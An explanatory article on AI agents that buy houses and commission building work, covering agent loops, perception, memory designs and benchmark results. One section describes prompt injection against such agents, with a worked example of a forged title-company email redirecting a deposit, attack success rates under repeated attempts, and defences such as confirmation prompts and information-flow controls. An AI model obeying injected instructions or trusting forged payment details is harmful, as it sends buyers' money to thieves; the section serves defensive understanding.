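# AI agents for long, costly tasks: how they perceive, remember, act and learn, and what happens when they buy property or commission building work

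## What does handing an AI agent a house purchase or a building job involve?

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it observe, use tools and take many steps towards a goal. The goal can range from booking a table to one of the largest transactions a private person ever makes, such as buying a house. The agent's design, its reliability and the law around it matter a great deal in transactions that large.

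Suppose a buyer asks an AI agent to buy a house for at most $450,000, outside any flood zone, and then have a $90,000 extension built. The request covers up to $540,000 of spending but leaves most questions open, such as whether the $450,000 includes closing costs, what the agent should do if the perfect house costs $455,000, and whether the garden matters more than the commute.

Many people say they would let AI handle much of a home purchase, though the figures come from companies with a commercial interest. LendingTree, an online loan marketplace, found that 37 percent of respondents would let AI manage a whole home purchase with minimal human input, according to Dwell's *Is AI Replacing Realtors?* and LaForge (2026), *Americans are turning to AI to survive a brutal housing market*. Veterans United Home Loans, a mortgage lender, found that 53 percent of prospective buyers were comfortable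 with no direct human involvement. But Han (2026), in *Consumers use AI in homebuying, agents shift to advisor role*, reported that only 25 percent felt very comfortable closing the deal on their own. Few of the respondents are likely to have tried buying a home this way.

### From language model to AI agent

A language model only computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, write this as P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) and give the example "I went to the", which might continue with "market" or "beach". Software samples one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a program puts it back into the input. A language model on its own can therefore write a convincing offer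 letter, but it cannot send the letter, and the next call has no record of it.

The surrounding program supplies the rest by repeating a loop. For the invented buyer, one turn might go like this:

1. **Observe.** The program places the buyer's request, the notes so far and the latest result, say a listing at $438,000, in the model's context window, the limited amount of text and images it can take in at one time.
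2. **Decide.** The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, a structured request to look up the address on a flood map.
3. **Act.** The program carries out the lookup.
4. **Record.** The program stores the answer, "high-risk zone", and on the next turn the model has grounds to drop the house and ask for another listing.

The loop needs a way to stop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the usual stopping conditions: the model replies without a tool call, it produces a final output of a set type, an error occurs, or the run reaches its maximum number of turns. During a purchase that takes months, the loop will stop many times. The agent has nothing to do while the lender considers the application, for example, and something outside the model, such as a timer or an incoming email, has to start the loop again later.

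Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, put the same loop into mathematics, as a controller acting on a world that it sees only in part. At step t the world is in a state Sₜ, which includes the condition of the roof. The rest follows in order:

- The AI agent receives an observation, Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ), for instance the listing photographs.
- It updates its memory, Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁), where Zₜ₋₁ is its previous reasoning and Eₜ₋₁ the feedback from its last action.
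- The model samples new reasoning, Zₜ ~ P(Zₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ), and then an action, Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ).
- The action moves the world to Sₜ₊₁, and the cycle starts again.

The agent chooses its action based on its memory and reasoning, never directly on the state of the world. If the roof leaks and no photograph shows it, better reasoning will not reveal the leak. At most, it can lead the agent to send an inspector. The agent's reasoning and action are also both sampled randomly, so it could buy different houses if given the same request twice.

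### Chatbot, fixed workflow, AI agent

These systems differ in who chooses the next step. With a chatbot, the user does. If the invented buyer asks whether $438,000 is a fair price, reads the answer and then calls a broker (a human real estate agent), the software has only advised. A system that only answers questions does not count as an agent in OpenAI's *Building agents*.

In a fixed workflow, the developer chooses the steps in advance. For example, a program might fetch new listings every morning, use a model to score them, and email the five best to the buyer. The main distinction in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* is between workflows, which follow "predefined code paths", and agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Given the same listings, an agent might find that the five best houses are all on one flood plain and extend the search to the next county,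 even though no code prescribes that step.

People use the term "agent" more loosely than these definitions suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition and, for its own study, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, which includes many fixed workflows. It is therefore hard to tell from a product's label who chooses the steps, so it helps to ask what happens at each one.

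Homa, a home-buying service in Florida, splits the work between AI and people. FOX 26 Houston's *AI is enabling some homebuyers to skip the realtor* described a pharmacist who used it to buy a $420,000 house in the Tampa area, and put his saving in commission at about $10,500. The AI searches listings and produces a pricing analysis. People paid by the hour open the houses for tours. A human broker reviews every offer, negotiates with the seller's side, reviews the contract and helps with closing. The report relies on interviews with the chief executive and one satisfied customer, but even they describe people handling the stages that commit money.

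Anthropic recommends fixed workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones, where nobody can predict the number of steps. A house purchase includes both, since the closing follows much the same order every time but search and negotiation are open-ended. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a shift in practice towards a mixture, in which developers specify the permitted transitions between steps and the model makes the local decisions. That seems the sensible design for the invented buyer. The model would decide how to search, but the code would block any offer until the flood lookup had returned a result.

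### The parts of an AI agent

CoALA, a scheme by Sumers and colleagues, provides the most useful vocabulary for describing what goes on inside an agent. They adapted it from older programs such as Soar, which imitated human thinking with large sets of if-then rules. In each cycle Soar compared its rules with the current situation and applied the one that fitted best. CoALA keeps that structure but replaces most of the hand-written rules with a language model.

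The AI agent combines the model with a working memory for the current decision cycle and a long-term memory for past events, facts and procedures. Its internal actions affect only these memories. *Retrieval* copies something from long-term memory into working memory, *reasoning* uses the contents of working memory to produce new contents, and *learning* writes to long-term memory. Its external actions act on the outside world, such as a website, a person or a robot. In the planning stage of each cycle, the AI agent proposes possible actions, evaluates them and selects one. It then executes that action, observes the result and begins the next cycle.

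For the invented buyer, a cycle could start with the program retrieving a note that the seller has already cut the price once. The program then reasons about what to do next and proposes two options, offering $425,000 today or first asking for the seller's list of known defects. It evaluates both and chooses to ask. It sends the email, then stores the date as a learning action.

Many early AI agents left out most of that planning. ReAct, an influential design from 2022, reasons once and then acts, without comparing alternatives. This is harmless in a web search, where a poor query wastes almost nothing, but comparing alternatives is worth the effort before making an offer on a house.

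CoALA also covers what an AI agent should be allowed to change. Sumers and colleagues use the example of a shopping assistant that can read and write its record of past dealings with customers but can only read the stock list and its own code. By the same logic, the buyer's AI agent should be able to add notes on viewings but not edit the $450,000 ceiling. They separate an AI agent from its environment by what it controls, so a database that others can alter is part of the environment, while a private copy is part of the agent's memory. A flood map copied into the notes in March is therefore memory, and it may be out of date by June.

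CoALA is a way of describing systems. Its support is that a variety of existing designs fit into it; no experiment in the paper compares agents built to the scheme with agents built otherwise. Later surveys cut the parts differently:

- Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Agent*, name a profile (the AI agent's role and rules), memory, planning and action, with no separate part for perception.
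- Arunkumar and colleagues make perception a component in its own right, next to memory, action and profile, and place planning and learning in layers above.
- *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) manages with memory, tool use and planning.
- *LLM Agents* (2026), a preprint without peer review, adds coordination between several AI agents. It also reports that functions which developers used to build around the model are moving into the model itself.
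- Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, split the field in two, a thinking core and the execution of tasks, and put the weight on a lasting workspace of files, logs and permissions, together with reusable procedures.

Many of these differences are only in how the parts are classified, but two matter somewhat for property. A house buyer's evidence comes from photographs, scanned deeds and the building site itself, so perception should be treated as a separate part. A job that takes months also runs longer than any single session, so the agent needs a workspace that lasts between sessions.

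### The stages of the two jobs

The table follows the hypothetical buyer from first request to last repair. A "survey" is an inspection of the building's condition, and a title check is a search for other people's claims on the property. The entries roughly describe what usually applies in the United States, but state law and the terms of the contract can change almost any of them.

| Stage | Can the user undo it? | Does it bind the user in law? | Must someone be there? |
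|---|---|---|---|
| *House purchase* | | | |
| Brief | Yes | No | No |
| Search | Yes | No | For viewings |
| Valuation | Yes, less the fee | No | Often |
| Finance | Until the user signs the loan | From that signature | Rarely |
| Offer | Until the seller accepts | On acceptance, subject to its conditions | No |
| Survey and title check | Yes, less the fees | Only to pay for the reports | For the survey |
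| Signing | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes, with a notary |
| Payment | Rarely | It completes the deal | No |
| *Building job* | | | |
| Scope | Yes | No | For measuring |
| Quotes | Yes | Not until the user accepts one | Usually |
| Contract | Sometimes, for a few days | Yes | No |
| Permits | The user can withdraw an application | The permit's conditions do | Sometimes |
| Staged payments | Rarely | They carry out the contract | To check the work first |
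| Changes to the work | Until the builder starts on them | Once both sides agree | Often |
| Inspection | A repeat is possible until walls hide the work | A sign-off may | Yes |
| Defects | By repair, at a cost | A settlement does | Yes |

The early stages of both jobs consist largely of reading, comparing and asking questions, and mistakes there cost little. Mistakes become expensive at the few steps that commit or transfer money: the accepted offer, the closing signature, the transfer of funds, the building contract and the payments under it. A program can do the digital part of each step in seconds. The law of agency determines whether such a step counts as the user's own act.

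Experience with AI agents so far comes mostly from actions that cost little to undo. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface, and its own model classified only 0.8 percent of the actions as irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. The data cover a single provider, and the percentage ignores the cost of each action, so an email to a customer counts the same as a house deposit would. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool by its reversibility, its financial impact, the permissions it needs and whether it can change data or only read it. Its guide recommends human oversight of some actions, including payments, until the agent has proved reliable.

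### Why a grocery order is easier

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven traits of a task that affect how to delegate it, including criticality, duration, reversibility and verifiability (how hard it is to check the result). Nearly all of them make grocery shopping easy to delegate. If an AI agent orders the wrong milk, the user loses a few dollars, notices the same evening and can correct the mistake in next week's order.

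A single mistake can cost much more on a house than on groceries. A buyer who pays 3 percent too much for a $450,000 house loses $13,500 and may never find out. Building work is also harder to check than groceries, because the foundations of an extension are under concrete within days and a poor job may take years to show. Some of the buyer's wishes are matters of fact, such as being outside a flood zone, but others, such as a kitchen that feels light, depend on the buyer's judgment. For highly subjective tasks, Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to keep stepping in to specify what counts as good.

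Buying a house and having building work done are also hard because they take months and depend on other people. In that time, interest rates may change, a lender may ask for another document, or the builder's supplier may run out of windows. The AI agent has to deal with a seller, brokers, a lender, an inspector, a title company, a builder and a permit office, and it controls none of them. It also needs to know the buyer's income, savings and maximum price while it writes to a seller who would benefit from knowing that maximum.

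The work passes down a chain from buyer to AI agent to builder to subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation as handing over authority and responsibility as well as tasks. They warn that a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole length of a long chain if each party simply complies. They also acknowledge that a human may be cheaper for high-stakes work because of the cost of monitoring an AI agent.

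*Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) explains people's willingness to delegate a task to AI by their motivation, the task's difficulty and risk, and their trust in the machine. Buying a house is difficult and tedious, which makes delegation attractive, but it is also alarmingly risky, so the decision depends heavily on how much the buyer trusts the agent.

It is hard to build trust in an agent when the task rarely repeats. A household may order groceries fifty times a year and learn from the agent's errors which items to check, but most people buy a house only a few times in their lives. A company that serves thousands of buyers can learn from many more purchases than any single user makes. Even so, each house, seller and county is different, and some results, such as a leaking roof, will only become known after the purchase.

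## How does an AI agent perceive listings, contracts and building sites?

Everything an AI agent learns about a particular house enters the model's context window as text, images or sometimes sound. The same fact, such as the house's flood zone, might come from a database, a web page, a screenshot or a scanned report. These sources differ in what they leave out and how much they cost to use.

Before a language model can use a picture, an encoder turns it into numbers that represent its features, and a projector converts those numbers into the form in which the model handles words (de Lamo Castrillo, Gidey and colleagues, 2025, *Fundamentals of Building Autonomous LLM Agents*). The model can then reason about a photograph and its caption together.

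| Form | What the model receives | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words of an email or description | Layout and pictures | Lowest |
| Data from a program interface | Labelled fields, such as price or lot size | Anything the provider has no field for | Cheap per request, but a developer must build the connection |
| A web page's structure | The page's code, or its list of buttons and labels | How the page looks, and words inside pictures | Long pages fill the context window |
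| Screenshot with click coordinates | A picture of the visible screen | Whatever is further down the page or changes between screenshots | High, with a new picture after most actions |
| Scanned documents and plans | Page images, or text that software recovers from them | Faint print, table layout, exact scale | High for long documents |
| Photographs and camera stills | One view at one moment | Everything outside the frame or behind a surface | Moderate, plus someone or something to take them |
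| Speech | Sound or a transcript | Tone and sometimes the speaker's identity, in a transcript | Constant processing, with little time to answer |

Arunkumar and colleagues describe one agent that works from screenshots and gets distracted by advertisements and pop-ups, and another that invents click coordinates for small buttons. Voice systems have trouble when people interrupt them, as a builder on a noisy site would.

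Models are also poor at counting objects and judging exact spatial relationships in pictures, and they sometimes describe objects that are not there, according to de Lamo Castrillo and colleagues. One remedy, called Set-of-Mark, draws labelled boxes around parts of the picture so that the model can refer to them. Another supplies maps showing each object's outline and its distance from the camera. Both improved results on tests of recognising and counting objects. They could give the invented buyer a better count of the windows in a photograph, but not a reliable measurement of the room.

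### One listing and its flood report

Suppose the buyer's agent opens a listing for 12 Mill Lane, at $438,000. The program downloads the page's code, removes the menus and advertisements, and passes the model the price, the description, the photographs and a link to a flood report. The agent makes a tool call to fetch the report, a PDF. If the file contains text, software extracts it. If it is a scan, either the software uses character recognition to turn it into text or the model reads the page as an image. The program adds the report to the context window, which also holds the buyer's condition that the house be outside any flood zone. It then saves the model's answer on whether the house meets that condition.

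An error can enter when the software extracts the table. Suppose the report covers several neighbouring houses and puts number 12 in zone AE, a high-risk zone on US federal flood maps, and number 14 in zone X, where the risk is lower. The table runs over a page break, the software mixes up the rows, and the model receives "12 Mill Lane: X". Nothing in that line looks wrong, so the agent puts a house that fails the buyer's one firm condition at the top of the list. Rereading the extracted text would not reveal the error, but looking up the address on the official map probably would, because the map does not depend on the extracted table.

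A photograph can also miss a defect, as with the leaking roof. In one picture of the basement, a tall shelf covers a damp stain. If the agent notes "dry basement", it claims more than the picture shows. A better note is "no damp visible in one photograph", which leaves the question open for the inspector. Camera stills from the building site can hide defects in the same way.

### How well AI agents use a computer

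If a lender or permit office has no interface for programs, the agent has to use its website much as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Finding the right place to click has become the easier part. HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* explains that in the ScreenSpot tests, a model gets a screenshot and an instruction and has to point to the right spot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7 percent on the version for professional software, compared with 76.9 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

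Finishing a whole job is much harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent claims travel expenses using receipts spread across email and a bank's website, and a new email changes the task halfway through. The agents see the computer through screenshots and can take up to 500 steps. Software checks the result against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task.

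In June 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks, at about $72 each. None of the models the paper compares by task length completed a task expected to take a person more than 163 minutes. They could generally operate the software, but they lost track of conditions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

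OpenAI later reported 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but that is a partial score and cannot be compared with the 20.6 percent, which is binary accuracy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains the two measures. Binary accuracy counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score averages the share of checkpoints passed. An agent that passes 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints scores 74 percent on the partial measure and zero on the binary one.

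The tasks differed as well. OpenAI used an August release of the benchmark, ran only the tasks that work without internet access, and reported the best score at any effort setting. The nearest earlier figure is Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8 percent. The gap between 54.8 and 72.6 suggests real progress, but the tasks changed, so how much is uncertain.

Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists several newer ones:

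| System | Binary | Partial | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, which also helped create it |

Excluding the run with modified tasks, the best systems complete roughly a third of these jobs. Simular's result cost $15.70 per task, far less than the best run in June. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later, on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that it scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a different test, Agents' Last Exam. The gain may have little to do with reading screens, because *OSWorld 2.0* reports that graphical software is the main tool in only 34 percent of that test's public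 tasks.

Developers can also let the agent avoid the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that combines clicks with typed commands, which are useful for searching files and handling long documents. However, in XLANG Lab's tests, GPT-5.5 spent 78 percent of its effort on code, files and program interfaces, and it did worse when a condition appeared only on the visible page. An agent that submits a permit form through code could miss a warning that the website displays above the form.

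### Watching between tasks

Most AI agents look only at what their current task requires, so they may notice nothing between tasks. In *Agents in the Large*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026) propose a design called Pera to fill this gap. They distinguish *episodic tasks*, which produce a particular result for the user, from *lifecycle tasks*, which keep the agent's information and procedures fit for later work. Filing a permit application is an episodic task, while correcting a deadline that several later tasks depend on is a lifecycle task.

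Pera adds two components to the usual agent. A perception component keeps checking selected sources outside the agent, such as messages and websites, and inside it, such as notes and the results of earlier tasks. A control component judges whether a change matters and, if so, creates a task to deal with it. The agent cannot watch everything, so it uses the information it already has to choose where to look next. Dou and colleagues cite an earlier example, Guardian, a 1992 system that changed which information it inspected as a patient's condition changed.

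Suppose the permit office wants revised drawings for the buyer's extension by June 30. The agent notes the date, asks the architect for the drawings, sets a timer for June 25 and stops. On June 3 the office moves the deadline to June 16 and posts the change on its website without sending an email. An ordinary agent wakes on June 25, nine days after the new deadline. Its memory worked as intended, but the deadline it stored had changed.

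An agent built on Pera would have the permit page on its list of sources. It would notice the new date, confirm that the change applied to this application, correct its notes and look for anything else that depended on the old date, such as the architect's schedule. It would then create an episodic task to submit the drawings by June 16.

A simpler solution to this particular problem, though, is a short program that compares the date on the website with the stored one every morning and starts the agent if they differ. Pera would be more useful for changes that nobody thought to write a check for, such as a new drainage rule, but it is also hardest to know where to look for those. Constant checking costs money, and the agent may need the buyer's login to see the page. The model may also fail to act on a notice it is shown, since the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* missed new information even while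 they were working.

Pera is a conceptual framework, which Dou and colleagues illustrate with a case study. It identifies a gap in agents that stop and start over several months, but does not establish how well a model can judge which changes matter.

### When the agent mistakes data for an instruction

An agent that watches more sources reads more text written by strangers, some of which may be hostile. Prompt injection occurs when the model mistakes text in a page, file or message for an instruction from its user. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) attributes the problem to language models' inability to reliably distinguish a user's trusted instructions from untrusted data. Both enter the context window as tokens, and the model has to tell them apart by their content and any labels.

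Suppose the invented buyer owes a $9,000 deposit to a title company. A thief posing as the company emails the agent new bank details and asks it to pay today. If the agent takes the request as an order and pays, that is prompt injection. But the agent could also ignore the request and still believe the bank details. It would then save the new account number and send the thief the money when the buyer later told it to pay the deposit. This second case is ordinary fraud, which also catches people, and teaching the agent never to obey emails would not prevent it.

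Developers report rapid progress against prompt injection. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an automated attacker succeeded with 8.0 percent of its attacks on the model alone and 1.4 percent once safeguards were added. The attacker could make 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on the newer Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra claim further gains. But OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

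Attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after a hundred. With Opus 5, the figure was 2.0 percent after 15 attempts. A thief who knows that a house sale is under way may have weeks to keep sending messages.

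The way an agent perceives its surroundings also affects how often attacks on it succeed. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

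Two studies from outside the large developers seem to conflict. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried 140 multi-step browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none succeeded, though with a sample that size the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6 percent. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the original attacks succeeded on at most 4 percent of tasks, but when the attacker could revise them over up to 64 attempts, they succeeded on 31 percent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 95 percent against Kimi K2. The results probably differ because Saban wrote the attacks by hand and did not keep adapting them to the agent's responses. Saban also found that the same models were highly vulnerable when the injected text was in instruction files for coding agents, so safety in a browser does not carry over to every other kind of input.

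*BrowseSafe++* also separates attacks that make the agent change something from those that only alter its answer. Against Sonnet 5, the adapted attacks succeeded 7.9 percent of the time when they required a change and 40.6 percent when they needed only a false answer. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 28.5 and 81.4 percent. A thief can steal the deposit without having the agent make the payment, if the agent gives the buyer the wrong account number and the buyer pays.

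Developers combine several defences. According to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Google trains its models on examples of attacks and offers businesses two further safeguards for Gemini 3.5 Flash. One asks the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions, and the other stops the task when it detects an injection. Detection works best on attacks that resemble known ones. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), four defences cut the share of known malicious pop-ups that an agent clicked from 71.8 percent to between 0 and 7.3 percent. The paper's own attack pages still succeeded about 92 percent of the time under such defences.

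Microsoft marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, a technique called spotlighting. It has also developed FIDES, which controls where information can flow, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Such a system tracks where each piece of information came from and uses fixed rules to limit what the agent can do with it. Because the rules do not depend on the model's judgment, they still apply if the model is fooled.

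For the deposit, the payment tool could accept account numbers only from a record that the buyer has confirmed by calling the title company on a phone number obtained before the email arrived. Even if the agent believed the forged message, it could not send money to the new account. The same record should appear on the buyer's screen whenever the buyer makes the payment personally, because the agent's summary might contain the thief's number.

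## How does it remember and learn over a project that lasts months?

The invented buyer may need three or four months to buy the house, and at least as long again to have the extension built. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding program has to save an inspector's report from April, find it when the builder asks about the foundations in September, and put the right part in the context window.

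Dou and colleagues distinguish a long-horizon task, which has many steps but one objective, from a long-lived setting, in which several tasks share the same people, documents and decisions. Buying a property and commissioning building work together form a long-lived setting, because what the agent learned during the purchase still matters to the builder after closing.

### Four kinds of memory

Sumers and colleagues divide an agent's memory into four kinds.

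| Kind | What it holds | Example from the house purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Working | What the agent needs for the current decision | The seller's counteroffer of $432,000, the buyer's limit and tonight's deadline for replying |
| Episodic | Past events | "On March 14 the buyer viewed 8 Orchard Road and left after five minutes" |
| Semantic | Facts about the world and the agent itself | "The permit office wants two sets of drawings" |
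| Procedural | How to do things | The code that looks up an address on the flood map |

Procedural memory also has a hidden part, the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that hold skills such as writing a polite counteroffer. Sumers and colleagues consider it much riskier to let an agent rewrite its procedures than its records of facts and events, because a change can introduce bugs or let the agent get around its designers' intentions. A faulty flood lookup can do more damage than a wrong note about one viewing because it affects every house the agent checks.

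### Why a long context window is not enough

The simplest design would keep every email, listing and report in the context window. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) point out in *MemGPT* that, in the standard design of language models, computing time and memory grow with the square of the input's length, so doubling the text roughly quadruples both. They add that models make poor use of very long inputs. Context windows have grown a great deal since then, but the program still has to store the text somewhere and send it again for each call.

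Reading everything can still work well for a while. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) wrote scripts of facts about six fictional people, had a model turn them into chats and emails, and tested memory systems on about 380 questions with known answers. With three weeks of history, a model that read everything did as well as the memory systems or better. At nine weeks there was no clear winner, because the order of the top two depended on which model graded the answers. By then, the best memory system read about half as much text per question as the model that read everything.

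For the first few weeks of a house search, then, the buyer may be better off with an agent that rereads everything. Most purchases take longer than nine weeks, and building work adds more time, so the test doesn't show which approach is more accurate over the whole project.

### What happens to one note

Suppose the seller's broker mentions on the phone in March that the roof is only a few years old.

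1. **Writing.** The model reads the transcript and writes a note: "Seller's broker says the roof is a few years old". The program adds the date and the address. Mistakes at this stage are expensive later. In Spencer's tests, questions that relied on badly written notes failed 24 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for clean ones.
2. **Indexing.** A second model converts the note into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program stores the embedding with the note.
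3. **Retrieving.** In April the inspector asks how old the shingles are. The program converts the question in the same way, finds the notes with the closest embeddings and copies them into the context window. The search can succeed even though the note never mentions shingles.
4. **Summarising.** By May there are 80 notes on the house, and the model condenses them into a page. A careless summary could turn the broker's claim into "new roof".
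5. **Deleting.** The inspector then finds that the roof is about twenty years old. The note is now useless as evidence about the roof, but it is still a true record of what the broker claimed, which could matter in a dispute.

*PACMI* (2026) proposes keeping stale memories as history but no longer using them for current decisions. The program should delete other information entirely, such as the buyer's bank statements once nobody needs them. It also has to find and delete the summaries and embeddings it made from them.

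### The designs from 2023

Three projects from 2023 shaped how later agents store and find information. The first, *Generative Agents*, filled a simulated village with 25 characters run by ChatGPT. Each character had a "memory stream", a dated list in plain language of everything it had observed. From time to time, the program made the model reflect. It gave the model the 100 latest records, asked which three broad questions they could answer, retrieved memories on each question, and had the model draw conclusions that cited the records behind them. For the buyer, reflection might condense the records of six viewings into the conclusion "rejects houses on busy roads".

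A hundred people ranked the characters' interview answers by how believable they were. The full design ranked first, ahead of versions without reflection, planning or any memory. The ranking did not measure accuracy, which matters more to a house buyer.

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, built a memory for a companion chatbot. It keeps dated conversations, daily summaries, an overall summary and a running portrait of the user's personality. It also forgets, following a formula borrowed from psychology:

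R = e^(−t/S)

R is how much of a memory remains, t is the time since the last recall, and S is the memory's strength. S starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each recall, which also resets t to zero. If t counts days, R for a note the agent has never recalled falls to about 0.001 after a week. After four recalls, S is 5, and R is still about 0.25 a week after the last one.

Zhong and colleagues call the formula exploratory and highly simplified, and they included forgetting because it makes a companion seem more natural. Forgetting would be a problem in a house purchase. The buyer may mention once, in March, that a sister will own a third of the house, and the agent could forget this if nobody brings it up again before the title company asks whose names go on the deed.

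MemGPT borrows an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. Its context window has three parts: instructions that the model cannot change, a small block of key facts that it can edit, and a queue of recent messages. When the window is nearly full, at 70 percent for example, the program warns the model, which can then save anything important. When the window is full, the program replaces a batch of old messages with a summary. The originals remain in a database outside the window, where the model can search them with tool calls.

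MemGPT raised GPT-4's accuracy on questions about earlier chats from 32.1 to 92.5 percent. The comparison favored MemGPT because plain GPT-4 saw only a summary of those chats, but it shows how much a summary can lose. MemGPT later became the Letta platform, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a weakness of such designs called "memory blindness", in which, after a fact has gone into the archive, the model may have no sign that there is anything to search for.

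### How the agent could lose the flood rule

*Generative Agents* also introduced a way to choose which memories go into the context window. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most memories based on retrieval still use it. Each memory gets a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

*Recency* starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of simulated village time since the program last retrieved the memory, so it halves in a little under six simulated days. *Importance* is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives the memory when it is created. *Relevance* measures how close the memory's embedding is to that of the current situation. The program rescales each score to between 0 and 1, adds the three with equal weight, and includes the highest-scoring memories that fit in the prompt.

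Suppose a seller accepts the buyer's offer on a house in April. For the next 60 days the agent deals with the lender and the title company, and it never retrieves the rule "no flood zone". Then the sale falls through and the search starts again. The same day, a sales email arrives about a riverside house at $429,000. Sixty days is 1,440 hours, and 0.995 to the power of 1,440 is about 0.0007.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
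|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule "no flood zone" | 0.0007 | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| Today's sales email | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The importance and relevance values are invented, and the example assumes that rescaling barely changes recency. But even with the maximum relevance of 1.0, the rule would score only 1.9 and still lose.

The program includes as many memories as it has room for, so a single email would not displace the rule. But searching again adds dozens of new listings. If they fill the space, the model draws up its shortlist without the rule and has no reason to reject the riverside house.

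A developer could cut recency to a fifth of its normal weight, and the rule would then beat the email by 1.4 to 1.2. But the agent would be slower to pick up recent changes, such as a deadline that moved yesterday, and the rule could still lose when its relevance was low.

It is safer to keep such rules in a separate list of fixed constraints, such as "at most $450,000" and "outside any flood zone", and have the program include the whole list in every call without scoring it. Only the buyer should be able to change the list, so MemGPT's unchangeable instructions are a better pattern to follow than its block of key facts, which the model can edit. The model may still overlook a rule on the list, so the code that blocks offers until the flood lookup is done remains necessary.

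The list has to stay short, or it becomes another long document. Somebody also has to recognise what belongs on it. If the buyer mentions in passing that her father cannot manage stairs, that may be as firm a condition as the flood rule.

### What happens to memory over time

The best memory system for a short project may be a poor choice for a long one. One system that Spencer tested keeps a summary of limited size, which a model edits as new information arrives. At three weeks it did better than a system that stores facts as a network, with the source of each one. By week nine, the summary system's recall of early material had fallen from 96 percent to 72 percent because it had dropped old facts to make room, while the network system had reached 90 percent. A layered system that combines a complete store, an edited summary and a search for each question reached 93 percent.

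The test covered only six fictional users, and Spencer distributes the layered system as a free software library, so an independent replication would be useful. Other work that Spencer cites is consistent with the result, though. In one study, a model maintained its own memory of limited size, and its accuracy on questions about updated facts fell from 68 to 28 percent as the conversations grew 24 times longer. Another, MemoryArena, found that agents with nearly perfect scores on an older recall test failed badly when they had to use their memories to make a series of connected decisions. Buying a house requires such a series, so recall scores probably overstate how well an agent would do it.

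Newer tests also measure whether an agent gains experience. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 451 questions about websites on which an agent has already worked, such as how a procedure runs and which pitfalls to avoid. One of the paper's own methods saves records of past work as files and has a coding agent search them. It improved results strongly but was slow. The delay would rarely matter while the agent prepares a permit application, but it could during a phone call with the seller's broker.

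### Outdated facts

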